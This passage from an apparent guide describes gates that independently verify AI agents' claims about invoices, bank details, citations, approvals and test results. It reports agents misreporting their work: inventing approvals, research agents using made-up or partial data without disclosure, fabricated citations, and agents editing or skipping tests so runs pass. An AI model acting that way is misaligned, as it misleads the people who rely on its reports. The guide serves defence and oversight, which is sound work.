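2. The agent sends the details to a trusted screen, which no language model may control.
3. The user reads the details there and approves them, for instance with a fingerprint.
4. The screen signs two mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment. Both are tied to the merchant's checkout by a hash.
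5. The company that holds the user's card details verifies the payment mandate and releases a payment token.
6. The merchant verifies the goods mandate against the cart and takes the payment.

Under AP2, if the price changes after approval, the hash no longer matches and the merchant must refuse the mandate. Every verification has to run in ordinary code, not in a language model. AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, which is the right assumption for a release gate too.

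A user can also sign an "open" mandate in advance, such as permission to spend up to $1,000 on two concert tickets. The agent later signs the specific purchase with its own key, and the merchant and payment company check that the purchase is within the user's limits. This is weaker evidence than approval of a particular cart because it proves only that the user agreed to the limits, which would also allow the agent to buy poor seats for $999.

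Companies should check whose key signed a mandate. AP2 allows the agent's provider to sign with its own key instead of the user's. The signature then shows only that the provider claims the user approved, and a dishonest provider could sign without asking. To stop an agent from using the same permission twice, AP2 forbids it to reuse an open mandate unless it has received a rejection. Because the agent may be the attacker, whoever verifies the mandates should also keep a list of the ones already used.

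AP2 would not help with invoice NT-2291 yet, because it supports payments such as credit and debit cards, and real-time bank transfers are still on its roadmap. A mandate also covers only the user's permission. If a manager at the manufacturer approved a payment to the thief's account, the mandate would accurately record that approval.

### Paper and PDF invoices

Many suppliers still send paper invoices or PDFs with no signature, and a genuine-looking layout is not evidence of who made them. UNU describes a hypothetical traveler who submits an AI-made boarding pass with the right logo, a plausible ticket number and a realistic barcode, and argues that staff often approve such claims without question. It suggests comparing the pass with the booking record and the card statement, which would be much harder for the traveler to fake.

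The same approach works for invoices. The gate should use an unsigned document only to find the source record, and then rely on that record. For a PDF from a Mexican supplier, it would read the fiscal folio, look it up with SAT, and compare the details SAT returns with those in the packet. If the PDF and SAT's record disagree, the gate should hold the payment.

The gate should get the tax authority's address from its own fixed list of systems and take only the identifier from the document. A link or QR code in a forged PDF can open a convincing copy of the authority's website.

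When an unsigned file arrives, the company can compute and store its hash. This doesn't identify the issuer, but it lets the gate detect any later change, including one made by the agent. If the PDF in the packet has a different hash from the one the mail server received, the gate should discard the agent's copy and use the original.

In a country without a register, the identifier to trace is usually the purchase order number. An invoice that can't be traced to any record is an unsupported request for money, and the gate should hold it until an employee can explain what the company bought.

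## Checking invoices and bank details against independent records

The signature on NT-2291 proves that Northgate is asking for $48,600. To find out whether the manufacturer owes that much, and which account it should pay, the gate needs records that neither Northgate nor the agent wrote.

### What makes a record independent

A checker can test a record's independence by asking whether the person or agent that made the claim could have written the record. If so, the record only repeats the claim.

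The test matters most when a clerk questions an invoice and asks the sender for more paperwork. In *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice* (2026), an article from the British accountants' institute ICAEW, the lawyer Arun Chauhan describes a team that queries an invoice because it has no record of agreeing to the work. He warns that someone can use AI to create an email thread "agreeing the price, within 10 minutes", with suitable names, logos and time zones. The thread will match the invoice because the same person made both.

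A rough calculation shows that such a thread is weak evidence. Suppose that 1% of queried invoices are false, and that honest suppliers can produce a supporting thread 95% of the time and fraudsters 90% of the time. Receiving the thread lowers the chance that the invoice is false only from 1% to about 0.95%. Suppose instead that the clerk looks for a purchase order in a system the sender can't write to, and that 95% of honest invoices have one but only 2% of false ones do. Finding the order lowers the chance from 1% to about 0.02%.

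A record can also lose its independence. If a clerk copies the new bank account from the email into the vendor master file, the two will match only because one was copied from the other. The gate should check against the account that the file held before the email arrived.

The test doesn't protect against people who work together, such as a warehouse clerk who signs for goods that a friend's company never delivered.

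### The lookups in order

The gate first checks who the supplier is, then what the company owes, and finally where the money should go.

| Lookup | Who controls the record | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier in the vendor master file | The buyer's staff who maintain supplier records | An employee added a fictitious supplier, or copied details from a forged email |
| Tax number and company registration | The tax authority and the company registrar | A fraudster registered a shell company, or quoted a real company's number |
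| Purchase order | The buyer's purchasing department | Someone mistyped the price, or created the order after the invoice arrived |
| Goods receipt | The buyer's warehouse | A clerk copied the quantity from the delivery note without counting |
| Contract price | Both companies signed it, and the buyer keeps a copy | A later amendment changed the price |
| Earlier payments | The buyer's accounts department, with the bank's statements as a check | An earlier payment is under another supplier or invoice number |
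| Owner of the bank account | The bank that holds the account | A fraudster opened an account in a similar name |

The gate should run all seven even if one fails, so that a clerk can raise every problem with the supplier at once.

Public registers are better at showing that a company exists than at showing who sent an invoice, because anyone can copy a registration number from a real company's website. They are still useful for finding companies that have closed or never traded. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *New Do Not Pay Dataset Strengthens Program Ability to Prevent Improper Payments* (2026) announces that US federal agencies can now search OpenCorporates, a database of company registrations, to find businesses that no longer operate or were created falsely to obtain federal money. They can also check whether a business was active on the date it applied for funds. An accounts department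 should likewise compare a supplier's registration date with the date of the work, since a supplier that registered last month can't have delivered anything last year.

The gate should also confirm that the purchase order was created before the delivery, because an employee can create an order after a false invoice arrives so that the invoice has something to match.

Checking the order against the contract can catch mistakes in the order. If a buyer had typed $450 a unit instead of $400, an invoice at $450 would match the order exactly. In the Northgate case, the contract's price list also gives $400, so the order is right and the invoice is $5 too high.

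To check for earlier payments, the gate should search for invoice NT-2291 and also add up everything the company has paid against order 7714, in case Northgate has already billed some of the units under another invoice number. Finding duplicates that differ in several details requires the fraud detection methods described later.

### The three-way match

The three-way match compares the order, the goods receipt and the invoice line by line. When the gate fetches goods receipt GR-5530, the quantity is 108 units, not 120.

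| | Order 7714 | Receipt GR-5530 | Invoice NT-2291 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 120 | 108 | 120 | Fails: 12 units missing |
| Unit price | $400 | Not recorded | $405 | Passes within a 2% tolerance |
| Total | $48,000 | Not recorded | $48,600 | $43,200 supported |

A tolerance is the largest difference the company will accept without investigating. The price difference here is

($405 − $400) ÷ $400 = 1.25%

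which is inside the 2% that this example assumes. The match fails on quantity, however. The amount that the records support is the order price multiplied by the smaller of the quantities ordered and received, less any units the company has already paid for:

$400 × (108 − 0) = $43,200

The invoice is $5,400 higher than this. Of that, $4,860 is for the 12 missing units at $405 each, and $540 is the extra $5 on each of the 108 that arrived. The $5 difference is within the price tolerance, but the agreed price is still $400. Since the gate is holding the invoice anyway, the clerk should ask Northgate to correct both errors.

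Comparing only the order with the invoice would have missed the larger error. Both show 120 units, and the totals differ by 1.25%, so the company would have paid in full.

Before contacting Northgate, the clerk should ask the warehouse to look for the 12 units, which may have come in a second delivery. If the warehouse finds them, it should enter a new goods receipt instead of changing GR-5530. Otherwise it would be hard to tell an honest correction from an edit made to get the invoice approved.

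### Setting tolerances

Companies allow tolerances because small differences are common and take time to investigate. A sensible limit is roughly the amount at which an investigation starts to pay for itself. Suppose resolving a price difference costs $60 in staff time. A 2% tolerance on the Northgate order would let through an overcharge of up to $960, sixteen times that cost. On a $400 order, the same tolerance would hold up the invoice for a $9 difference.

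A percentage alone is therefore too loose for large orders and too strict for small ones. This company might do better to accept any difference below $60, whatever the percentage, and investigate anything above that. Under that rule, NT-2291 would fail on price as well as quantity, because the overcharge on the full invoice is $600.

Suppliers can exploit a tolerance once they know or guess it. A supplier that sells the company $3 million of goods a year at the agreed prices could add 1.9% to every invoice and collect an extra $57,000 without failing a match. If the company also allows 2% on quantity, a supplier could use both limits and overcharge by 4.04%. If the limit is a fixed dollar amount, a supplier can split one large invoice into many small ones to keep each overcharge under it.

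To catch small overcharges that stay within the tolerances, the company can keep a running total of the differences between each supplier's invoices and the agreed prices. Honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the agreed price, so a supplier whose invoices are nearly always slightly too high is worth questioning, even if each invoice passed. The agent doesn't need to know the tolerances, and withholding them makes it harder for anyone to extract them by prompt injection.

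### Services, and a match that left out the receipt

For services, an employee's recorded confirmation of the work replaces the goods receipt. That employee should be able to judge the work, and the record should name the order and the dates. For a fixed-price project, the employee might record acceptance of a finished stage. For hourly work, the consultant's own timesheet is not independent evidence, but the company can compare it with records such as building entry logs or changes to its code. For a software subscription, the company can count the active accounts.

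*TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes a system that traces agents' mistakes to faults in their instructions and reference material. In the paper's worked example, a simulated payment for services, a clerk asks an agent to validate a $45,000 invoice from Acme Consulting for a data migration project. The written procedure requires a three-way match. The agent finds the same amount on the purchase order and concludes that the invoice has passed, without looking for a receipt or any other record that the consultants did the work.

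The agent also missed warnings in the records it did retrieve. The order's general status was "approved", but a separate field showed that the procurement department's approval was still pending, and the field for competitive bids was empty. The supplier's entry was flagged for procurement review. The agent disregarded these warnings because its procedure, last updated in January 2024, required extra review only above $50,000. The company had lowered that threshold to $25,000 in October 2024. Every lookup ran without an error, the payment went out, and internal auditors discovered the breach afterwards.

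Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the outdated procedure. Correcting the threshold would have sent the invoice to procurement but would not have fixed the incomplete match. The old procedure already called for the receipt, and they don't list its absence among the agent's errors. A gate would prevent incomplete matches by requiring the identifiers of all three records before it reports a match. It should also read thresholds from the current policy instead of a copy in the agent's instructions.

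The contract lookup was superficial too. The agent confirmed that Acme had an active contract, which set a rate of $150 an hour and an annual limit of $200,000. At that rate, $45,000 pays for 300 hours. The agent did not check whether anyone had worked 300 hours, or how much of the annual limit Acme had already used.

The case shows how an agent can follow its instructions, complete a series of lookups successfully, and still approve a payment despite evidence in the company's own records that should have stopped it. Because the case is invented, it can't show how often agents make such mistakes.

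### Checking the name on a bank account

The match shows how much the company owes but not where to send the payment. The gate can start with the vendor master file, which lists a different account for Northgate from the one in the email. It can then check whether the new account belongs to Northgate.

Banks in several countries let payers check whether a name matches an account number before authorizing a payment. The payer enters both, and the payer's bank sends them to the bank that holds the account, which compares them with its own records. Neither an agent nor a thief with access to a supplier's email can edit those records, so the check is independent.

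Britain's version is called Confirmation of Payee. *Pay.UK publishes 2025 Annual Report*, from the operator of Britain's main payment systems, reports more than 2.7 million checks a day by the end of 2025. According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Specific Direction 17 (Confirmation of Payee)* (2026), over 99% of the providers that start payments on the country's instant payment network offer it. The rule that requires providers to take part is due to expire on November 1, 2026, but in July the regulator proposed removing that expiry date.

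Banks can be fined for omitting the check. Jones (2026), in *Bank of Ireland UK fined over £3.7m for payee regulation failures*, reports that the bank introduced the check 14 months late. In that time, its customers sent about £6.9 billion to more than 1.14 million new payees without it.

The European Union's equivalent is Verification of Payee, which banks and other payment providers in countries that use the euro have been legally required to offer for free since October 9, 2025. Those in other member states have until July 9, 2027. If the name the payer enters almost matches, the bank shows the payer the name on the account. If it doesn't match, the bank warns that the money may go to someone else. For payments to companies, some banks can compare a tax number or another official identifier instead of the name, which avoids spelling problems.

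Three of the European rules matter to an accounts department:

- The payer can ignore a warning and pay anyway. The gate has to act on the result, because an agent with access to the bank could simply continue.
- Businesses can opt out of the check when they submit many payments as one package, which is how accounts departments often pay. A company that has opted out should run the check earlier, when the gate examines the evidence packet.
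- A bank that fails to run the check properly must refund a payment that goes wrong as a result. A bank that gave a proper warning is not liable for a payment to the wrong account, so the company should keep the result.

The United States has no equivalent duty covering every bank transfer. PYMNTS's *Europe's Payee Checks Set the Pace as US Plans Take Shape* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve introduced a name check for financial institutions in January. The check compares a name with a routing and account number, initially relying on 12 months of past transactions, according to the Federal Reserve's *Payee Name Verification*. An account that a thief opened last week would probably have too little history for the check to confirm the name. Federal agencies can check an account's status and owner through a separate service from the Bureau of the Fiscal Service.

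Nacha, which writes the rules for the ACH network that carries many US bank transfers, has required account validation for WEB debits since March 2021, according to its *Risk Management Topics*. In a WEB debit, a company collects money that a customer authorized online, so the rule doesn't cover payments to suppliers. Newer rules offer those payments more protection. Fidelity Bank's *Nacha Fraud Monitoring Phase 2* explains that since June 22, 2026, businesses that send payments have had to validate payment instructions and have strong procedures for changed account details. The bank lists account validation among the controls they should consider.

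### What the published results show

In Britain, claims for payments to the wrong account have fallen by 59% since Confirmation of Payee began, and losses from some types of fraud by 20–40%, according to Pay.UK findings cited by the Payment Systems Regulator. These are comparisons over time, so other measures against fraud may explain part of the fall. Claims for payments to the wrong account may have fallen more because someone who mistypes a number isn't trying to get around the check, as a fraudster is.

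Many honest payments fail the check. *Verification of Payee consolidation in Europe and strong adoption in Luxembourg*, from Luxembourg's bankers' association ABBL, gives early results of 60% full matches, 19% close matches and 14% failures. In the other 7%, the bank couldn't perform the check. France had similar results in its first month, when 80% of 180 million checks gave a full or partial match, according to Natixis' *Verification of Payee*.

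If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent and every fraudulent payment fails the check, then at Luxembourg's failure rate 140 of the thousand would fail, and 139 of those would be honest. Britain's regulator repeats an estimate from Form3, a payments technology company, that payments with the wrong name are 25 times more likely to be fraudulent. That may be right, but most payments that fail the check would still be honest.

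Many failures probably occur because a supplier trades under one name and banks under another. EBA's *Key Challenges for VOP Matching Checks* (2025), a note by a group of European payments specialists, lists complex names and poor data among the main difficulties. A company can prevent many of these failures by running the check on its whole vendor master file and correcting the names when no payment is waiting. A later failure will then be a much stronger warning. Until then, the company should treat a failed check as a reason to call the supplier, not as proof of fraud.

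A match doesn't prove honesty either. The thief could register a company called Northgate Tooling in another state and open a real account in its name. ABBL points out that in the EU, fraud in which someone tricks the payer now accounts for most of the value of fraudulent credit transfers. The victim may enter the name and account number exactly as the fraudster supplied them, and the two may well match.

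### Calling the supplier back

Only Northgate can confirm whether it changed its account, and the company can't ask by replying to the email, because the thief would answer. In a callback, an employee calls the supplier on a number the company had on file before the request arrived. Eftsure's *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money* recommends this kind of separate confirmation for every new payee and every change of bank details, even if the request comes from an AI agent. The advice is sound, although Eftsure sells payment verification and so has an interest in giving it.

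The clerk in the manufacturer's accounts department finds Northgate's phone number in the vendor master file and checks that nobody has changed it recently, because a thief might send a new phone number in one email and a new bank account a month later. When the clerk calls, Northgate's finance manager says the company has never changed its account.

The gate rejects the new account, and the vendor master file keeps the old one. The clerk tells Northgate that someone has probably broken into its mailbox, then searches the company's other payments and supplier records for the thief's account number. Once Northgate corrects its invoice, the company can pay Northgate at the old account if the remaining checks pass.

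ICAEW describes a real case that began similarly. In 2024, criminals who had broken into a supplier's system sent an Australian construction firm an invoice with changed account details. The invoice came from the supplier's genuine email address, and the firm paid AU$900,000. Its bank recovered most of the money. Calling the supplier on a number already on file would probably have prevented the payment.

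The company has to start the call itself. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup joined a video meeting with what looked like the firm's chief financial officer and several colleagues. According to Eftsure, AI had generated all of them, and the employee approved 15 transfers totaling about US$25 million. Seeing and hearing the participants did not expose the fraud, because the fraudsters had set up the meeting.

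### How auditors ask for confirmation

Auditors have long asked banks and customers to confirm information in a company's accounts. PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023) sets the current US rules for this practice, called external confirmation, for financial years ending on or after June 15, 2025. The auditor must choose the items to confirm, send each request directly to the outside party and receive the reply directly, without either passing through the company under audit. PCAOB replaced the old standard partly because its inspectors kept finding problems, including auditors who had failed to keep control of the process.

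When an agent requests a payment, the gate or an independent employee should therefore contact Northgate. If the agent sends the question and reports the answer, the company has only another claim from the agent. The same applies if a clerk asks the employee who requested the payment to "check with the supplier".

Several of the PCAOB's detailed rules for auditors are also useful to an accounts department. For example, an auditor can send a form that leaves the figure blank for the other party to fill in, instead of asking them to confirm a figure. This can give more reliable evidence, although fewer people reply. A clerk on the phone can do the same by asking "Which account should we pay?" instead of reading out an account number, which a busy person may confirm without checking.

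Auditors can also send negative confirmations, which ask for a reply only if something is wrong. These provide much less evidence, and the PCAOB doesn't accept them as sufficient alone. Similarly, if the company emailed Northgate to say it would use the new account unless Northgate objected, silence wouldn't confirm the account, because Northgate may never have seen the email. The thief could have deleted it from the mailbox.

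The standard lists signs that someone may have intercepted a reply, such as a response from a different address or one that doesn't include the original request. If the reply goes to somebody else, the auditor must ask the sender to resend it directly to the auditor. An auditor also can't exchange these messages through an intermediary service if the company under audit could override the service's controls. A business that confirms bank details through an online portal should therefore find out whether the agent, or the employees who run it, can change the answers there.

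The standard does not count a spoken reply on its own, which makes it stricter than an ordinary callback. How strict the check should be depends on the answer. When Northgate denies changing its account, the call is enough to refuse the change, because a mistaken refusal causes only a delay. If Northgate had confirmed the new account, the company would have good reason to ask for written confirmation as well, through a channel other than the mailbox.

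The auditor must also consider whether the other party knows the answer and has a reason to mislead. Northgate is an excellent source for its own bank details, because it knows them and wants the money to arrive. It is a poor source on whether it delivered 108 units or 120, because it gains $4,860 if the company accepts the higher figure. To check the quantity, the company should rely on its own warehouse or the carrier's shipping documents. The PCAOB lists shipping documents among the alternatives when an auditor can't get a reliable confirmation of what a customer owes.

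## Checking references, approvals and records of work

Agents also cite journal articles, court decisions, managers' approvals and test results. The gate can look up each of these in its own register, but what a missing entry means depends on the register.

### Published references

Suppose an agent wants to file a safety report that cites a journal article. The gate checks the citation in four steps:

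1. Look up the identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent code that a publisher registers for an article) or a PubMed number.
2. Compare the title, first author, year and journal in the register's entry with those in the citation.
3. Check whether the journal has retracted the article.
4. Open the cited passage.

A working link doesn't prove that a citation is real. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, researchers asked GPT-4o, now an old model, for literature reviews on mental health. It made up 35 of its 176 citations. It supplied DOIs for 33 of the made-up ones, and 21 of those DOIs led to unrelated articles. A program that only tested links would have passed all 21, but comparing each cited title with the title of the linked article would have caught them.

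The third step needs its own lookup because a retracted article usually keeps its DOI and the link still opens. A retraction can also come after the agent has cited the work, so the gate should check for one just before the action. The fourth step leads to the support check, which is a separate judgment.

The comparison in the second step has to allow for small differences. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, ran 100 references from two academic search tools through a checking service, which flagged seven as suspicious, but all seven were real. Some had no DOI, some had appeared under a different title in an earlier version, and one search tool had shortened the title "Cite Unseen" to "Unseen".

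Other checkers raise far more false alarms. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) checked 104 references by hand and found 71 sound and 33 with problems, such as a wrong title, a wrong DOI or no trace of the work. They then ran five of these checkers on the same references.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
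|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The references came from only three documents, and 26 of the 33 problems were in one of them, so the ranking could easily change with other papers. But every tool wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the sound references. Badalova and Mayr attribute this to errors in reading references from PDFs, gaps in the databases and incomplete entries. A gate can avoid the PDF-reading errors by having the agent submit the identifier, title, author and year as separate fields.

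### How two audits counted fabricated references

Two teams have each searched about 2.5 million papers for references to works that don't exist. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published their audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026. It covered papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers.

Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) describes how researchers checked biomedical references for fabrication. Of 125.6 million references, 97.1 million had a PubMed number. When the number led to an article that didn't match the citation, the researchers searched for the cited work in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If they found it, they counted the mismatch as a reference error, a real work cited with the wrong number. If none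 of the four had it, they counted the reference as fabricated. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that they used AI to separate fabrications from formatting differences, such as abbreviated titles.

Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Most of the affected papers had only one or two, but in one paper 18 of the 30 references were fake, according to a news release from the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit. At the time of the audit, publishers had done nothing about 98.4% of the affected papers.

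Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, covered more fields. They took 111 million references from PubMed Central and three collections of early drafts: arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. They ignored identifiers and searched for each title:

1. They looked for the title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1% of references.
2. A language model removed entries that were probably not academic works, such as news articles, which left 2.33% unmatched.
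3. They extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search, which left 1.54%.
4. They searched Google Scholar for the rest.

They didn't call any single leftover reference fabricated. Some titles had failed to match before people used language models to write papers, and that earlier rate gave them a baseline. They counted only the excess:

excess = (unmatched rate now − unmatched rate before 2023) × number of references

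If the rate rose from 1.0% to 1.3% in a month with a million references, the excess would be 3,000 references. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. The total of 146,932 for 2025 assumes that the trends up to August continued to the end of the year.

The two audits would differ on a real work that no database lists, such as a 1987 report from a small engineering institute. Topaz and colleagues would count it as fabricated if the citation carried another article's PubMed number and their filters missed the mistake. Zhao and colleagues would leave it unmatched, but their baseline should account for it because authors cited such reports before 2023 too. That works only if authors still cite obscure works about as often as they used to. If they now cite more unindexed datasets or software manuals, for example,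 some of the excess unmatched citations refer to real works.

The results differ greatly even though the number of papers is similar. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 hallucinated references in PubMed Central alone for August 2025, about twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. The main reason is probably that Topaz and colleagues excluded every reference without a PubMed number, which invented articles often lack. They also tested how many of their flagged references were fabricated, but not how many fabricated references they had missed. Their count is therefore best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues also call their estimate a likely lower bound, but it depends on the baseline and could be wrong in either direction.

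A gate has to decide about one reference at a time, so it can't subtract a baseline. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, is a better guide here. It checked 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed 30 as hallucinated. The checks were deliberately cautious, so some of the others may also have been fake, but a company that rejected every unmatched reference would reject many real ones. The gate should hold the report while a person looks for the cited work on the publisher's site or in a library catalog.

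A fake reference can also match a database entry. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these that they couldn't link to any real publication. Their procedure accepted a title if several papers had cited it, so it would have accepted a fake that several authors had copied. An entry based only on citations fails the test of independence, so the gate should rely on an entry that the publisher deposited, or on the article itself.

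Publication also doesn't show that anyone checked the references. Zhao and colleagues traced bioRxiv drafts to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the drafts' hallucinated references remained in the published versions.

### Court citations

A US court citation such as 576 U.S. 644 gives a volume, a reporter (a series of published decisions) and a page. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* describes a service that looks up these citations among the 18.1 million in CourtListener, the organization's legal database. The service returns one of five codes, which a gate should treat differently.

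| Code | Meaning | What the gate should do |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | The database has the citation | Compare the case name, court and year |
| 300 | The citation fits more than one decision | Use the name and court to choose |
| 400 | The database has no such reporter | Hold the filing and ask for a correct citation |
| 404 | The citation is well formed, but the database doesn't have it | Search the court's docket |
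| 429 | The request contained too many citations | Look this one up later |

Code 404 doesn't prove that a case is fake. LawSites' *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025) describes a reviewer's test of a checker that uses this database. The checker flagged the citations he had made up, but also some real cases that had only a number from Westlaw, a commercial legal database. It rejected other real cases because his brief abbreviated their names. The lookup doesn't cover statutes or law journals.

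The docket is the court's own list of its cases and the documents filed in each, so checking it can settle many of these doubts. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, lawyers cited *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a decision that an AI model had made up and attributed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. A search of that court's docket for the two parties would have found no such case.

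The search must specify both parties and the right court. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that a real case, *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings*, came before a New York federal court in 2008. A program that searched every court for "Varghese v. China" could have returned that case as a match.

The fake decision then entered the databases that lawyers use to check citations. The judge attached a copy of it to his opinion as a warning, marked "DO NOT CITE OR QUOTE AS LEGAL AUTHORITY". Westlaw and Lexis loaded the full text and added links to the citations in it, which led to other fake cases. They replaced the text with an image within a few days. Until then, someone searching Westlaw for a sentence from the decision could have found it, but the Eleventh Circuit's docket would have had no entry because nobody had filed the case.

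Both databases have also occasionally linked a fake case to the real case with the same citation, much as a DOI can open the wrong article. Comparing the case names exposes the mismatch. Opening the decision is the only way to catch a made-up quotation or a false account of what the court decided. The gate should also check whether a later court has overturned the decision, as it checks whether an article has been retracted.

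By early June 2026, courts had discussed improper use of AI in a filing in 1,058 US cases, according to a count cited by UNC Law Library. People without a lawyer account for about 60% of them. In March, a federal appeals court fined two Tennessee lawyers $15,000 each for briefs with more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations. LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the court didn't expressly find that AI had produced them. A gate doesn't need to establish whether AI invented a case, because the lookup is the same either way.

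Agents can now run such searches themselves. *CourtListener is now available inside Claude* (O'Diah, 2026) announces a connection that gives AI agents direct access to CourtListener's case law and federal court filings. This should reduce invented citations, but the gate should still repeat the lookup.

### Approvals

An approval is usually easier to check than a publication because the company keeps the only register of approvals. The gate searches the approval system by the identifier of the item that needs approval, and reads who approved it, what they approved, the amount, the date of approval and the expiry date.

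The agent in the Northgate case said it had confirmed the approval, but its log contained no search of the approval system. The gate ran the search and found one entry.

| Field | What the payment of NT-2291 needs | What the entry contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Someone who may approve this amount and didn't request the payment | A manager who meets both conditions | Passes |
| Object | Invoice NT-2291 | Purchase order 7714 | Fails |
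| Amount | $48,600 | Up to $45,000 | Fails |
| Date | Before the payment, with no withdrawal since | Before the order, not withdrawn | Passes |
| Expiry | Still in force today | Still in force | Passes |

The agent's claim sounds plausible because a manager did approve something connected with this purchase. But the approval entry is for $3,600 less than the invoice, so the gate holds the payment. The gate should also report that, before the agent was involved, someone placed the order for $48,000, which was $3,000 over the approved limit.

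Some companies let the approval of an order cover the invoices that follow from it. Under that rule, a corrected invoice for $43,200 would fit. The gate would then have to keep count of what remains:

remaining approval = limit − payments already made under it

A payment of $43,200 would leave $1,800 of the $45,000 limit. If the 12 missing units arrived later, they would cost $4,800 and need a new approval. A gate that compared each invoice separately with the limit would allow both payments, which total $48,000. Two requests that arrive at the same moment can cause the same overspending, since both may be checked against the full balance, so the gate should reserve the amount in the same operation that checks the balance.

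The gate should never accept a quoted message in place of an entry, even if the quotation looks exact. Agents have invented users' answers and approvals, as the cases from Transluce and Anthropic showed, and an employee can do it just as easily. Even a genuine message is often too vague. "Fine by me, go ahead" doesn't name an amount or an expiry date, and the manager may have been answering a question about another invoice. If the manager did agree by email or chat, entering the approval in the system takes a minute.

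The manager has to make that entry personally, from an account that the agent can't use.

### Tests and other finished work

When an agent asks to release code because the tests pass, the gate should get the test result from the build server, which assembles and tests each version of a program. The agent supplies only the version's identifier. The gate finds the test run for exactly that version and reads the log.

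A test run that contains no tests can still report "passed", so the gate should also compare the number of tests with the previous version's and check whether the agent skipped, deleted or edited any. If the agent did, a person should review the changes before the gate accepts the result.

If the build server has no log for that version, the gate can rerun the tests on a clean copy that the agent can't access. Some tests occasionally fail even when the code is correct, for example because the network is slow. If 50 tests each fail this way 1% of the time, independently, about 40% of runs (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) will have at least one such failure. Rerunning only the failed tests on the same code resolves most of these failures, but it could let through a real fault that appears only sometimes.

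Nobody can rerun a phone call or an inspection, so the gate has to check for a record of it in another system. If an agent says it called a customer, the phone company's record can confirm the number, time and length of the call, but not what anyone said.

### AI systems that left things out of their papers

Research is harder to check because an experiment may take days to repeat and readers usually see only the final paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that plan experiments, run them and write up the results.

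The researchers invented a task so that the systems couldn't have seen it in training. The task was to learn a hidden rule that sorts strings of colored shapes into two groups. In one experiment, the researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data. Even a perfect solution would then match only about 80% or 70% of the answers, so a much higher score would mean something had gone wrong.

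The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of 20 runs and 97.48% in another. In these four runs and one more, it had used only part of the data or made up its own dataset. Agent Laboratory did each of these once, and neither of its papers disclosed the change. The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes didn't disclose it either. The researchers had suspected that the systems might look at the test answers, but found that they hadn't.

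NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, which draws on the *Science* report, describes the agents as fabricating results when experiments didn't go as expected. The study's own account is milder. Agent Laboratory wrote in its log that it made up a dataset to speed up training or prototyping. That might have been acceptable if its final paper had mentioned it, but without that disclosure readers would be misled whatever the reason.

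Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model could detect faults in such work. They gave it either the finished paper alone or the paper with the logs and code. It judged 200 projects for each of four faults, and half of the projects had the fault.

| Fault | Paper alone: caught | Paper alone: false alarms | With logs and code: caught | With logs and code: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
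| Choosing unsuitable test datasets | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Letting test data into the training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Choosing a flattering measure of success | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best of several attempts | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44.3% | 78.3% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the reviewer did little better than chance. Adding logs and code raised the share of faults it caught to nearly 80%. Made-up data wasn't among the four faults, so this figure doesn't show how often such a review would catch it. The researchers also planted some of the faults, because the systems rarely or never committed them.

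The false alarms matter more outside the experiment, where fewer projects are faulty. If 50 of 1,000 projects had a fault, the reviewer would catch about 39 of them and wrongly flag 285 of the other 950, so only about one flag in eight would be right.

If the company supplied the real data, made-up data is easier to check for than most of these faults. The gate can compare the hash of the file the code loaded with the hash of the original. It also has to confirm that the code used the whole file.

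Both systems ran on models that are now old, but other systems have the same problem. In *MLReplicate* (2026), all four research systems that reached human evaluation produced fabricated or unsupported experimental content.

Reviewers also do better when the log is well organized. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), AI auditors who looked for incorrect claims in the work of several research agents were more accurate with the provenance that the DiscoveryAgent system records than with a coding agent's folder of logs, code and figures. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that links claims to their sources, code and experiments. An audit of its work in three fields found unresolved mismatches in between 3.6% and 16.7% of the links checked. That was better than three other systems, but it means even a well-kept record needs checking.

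### Personal records

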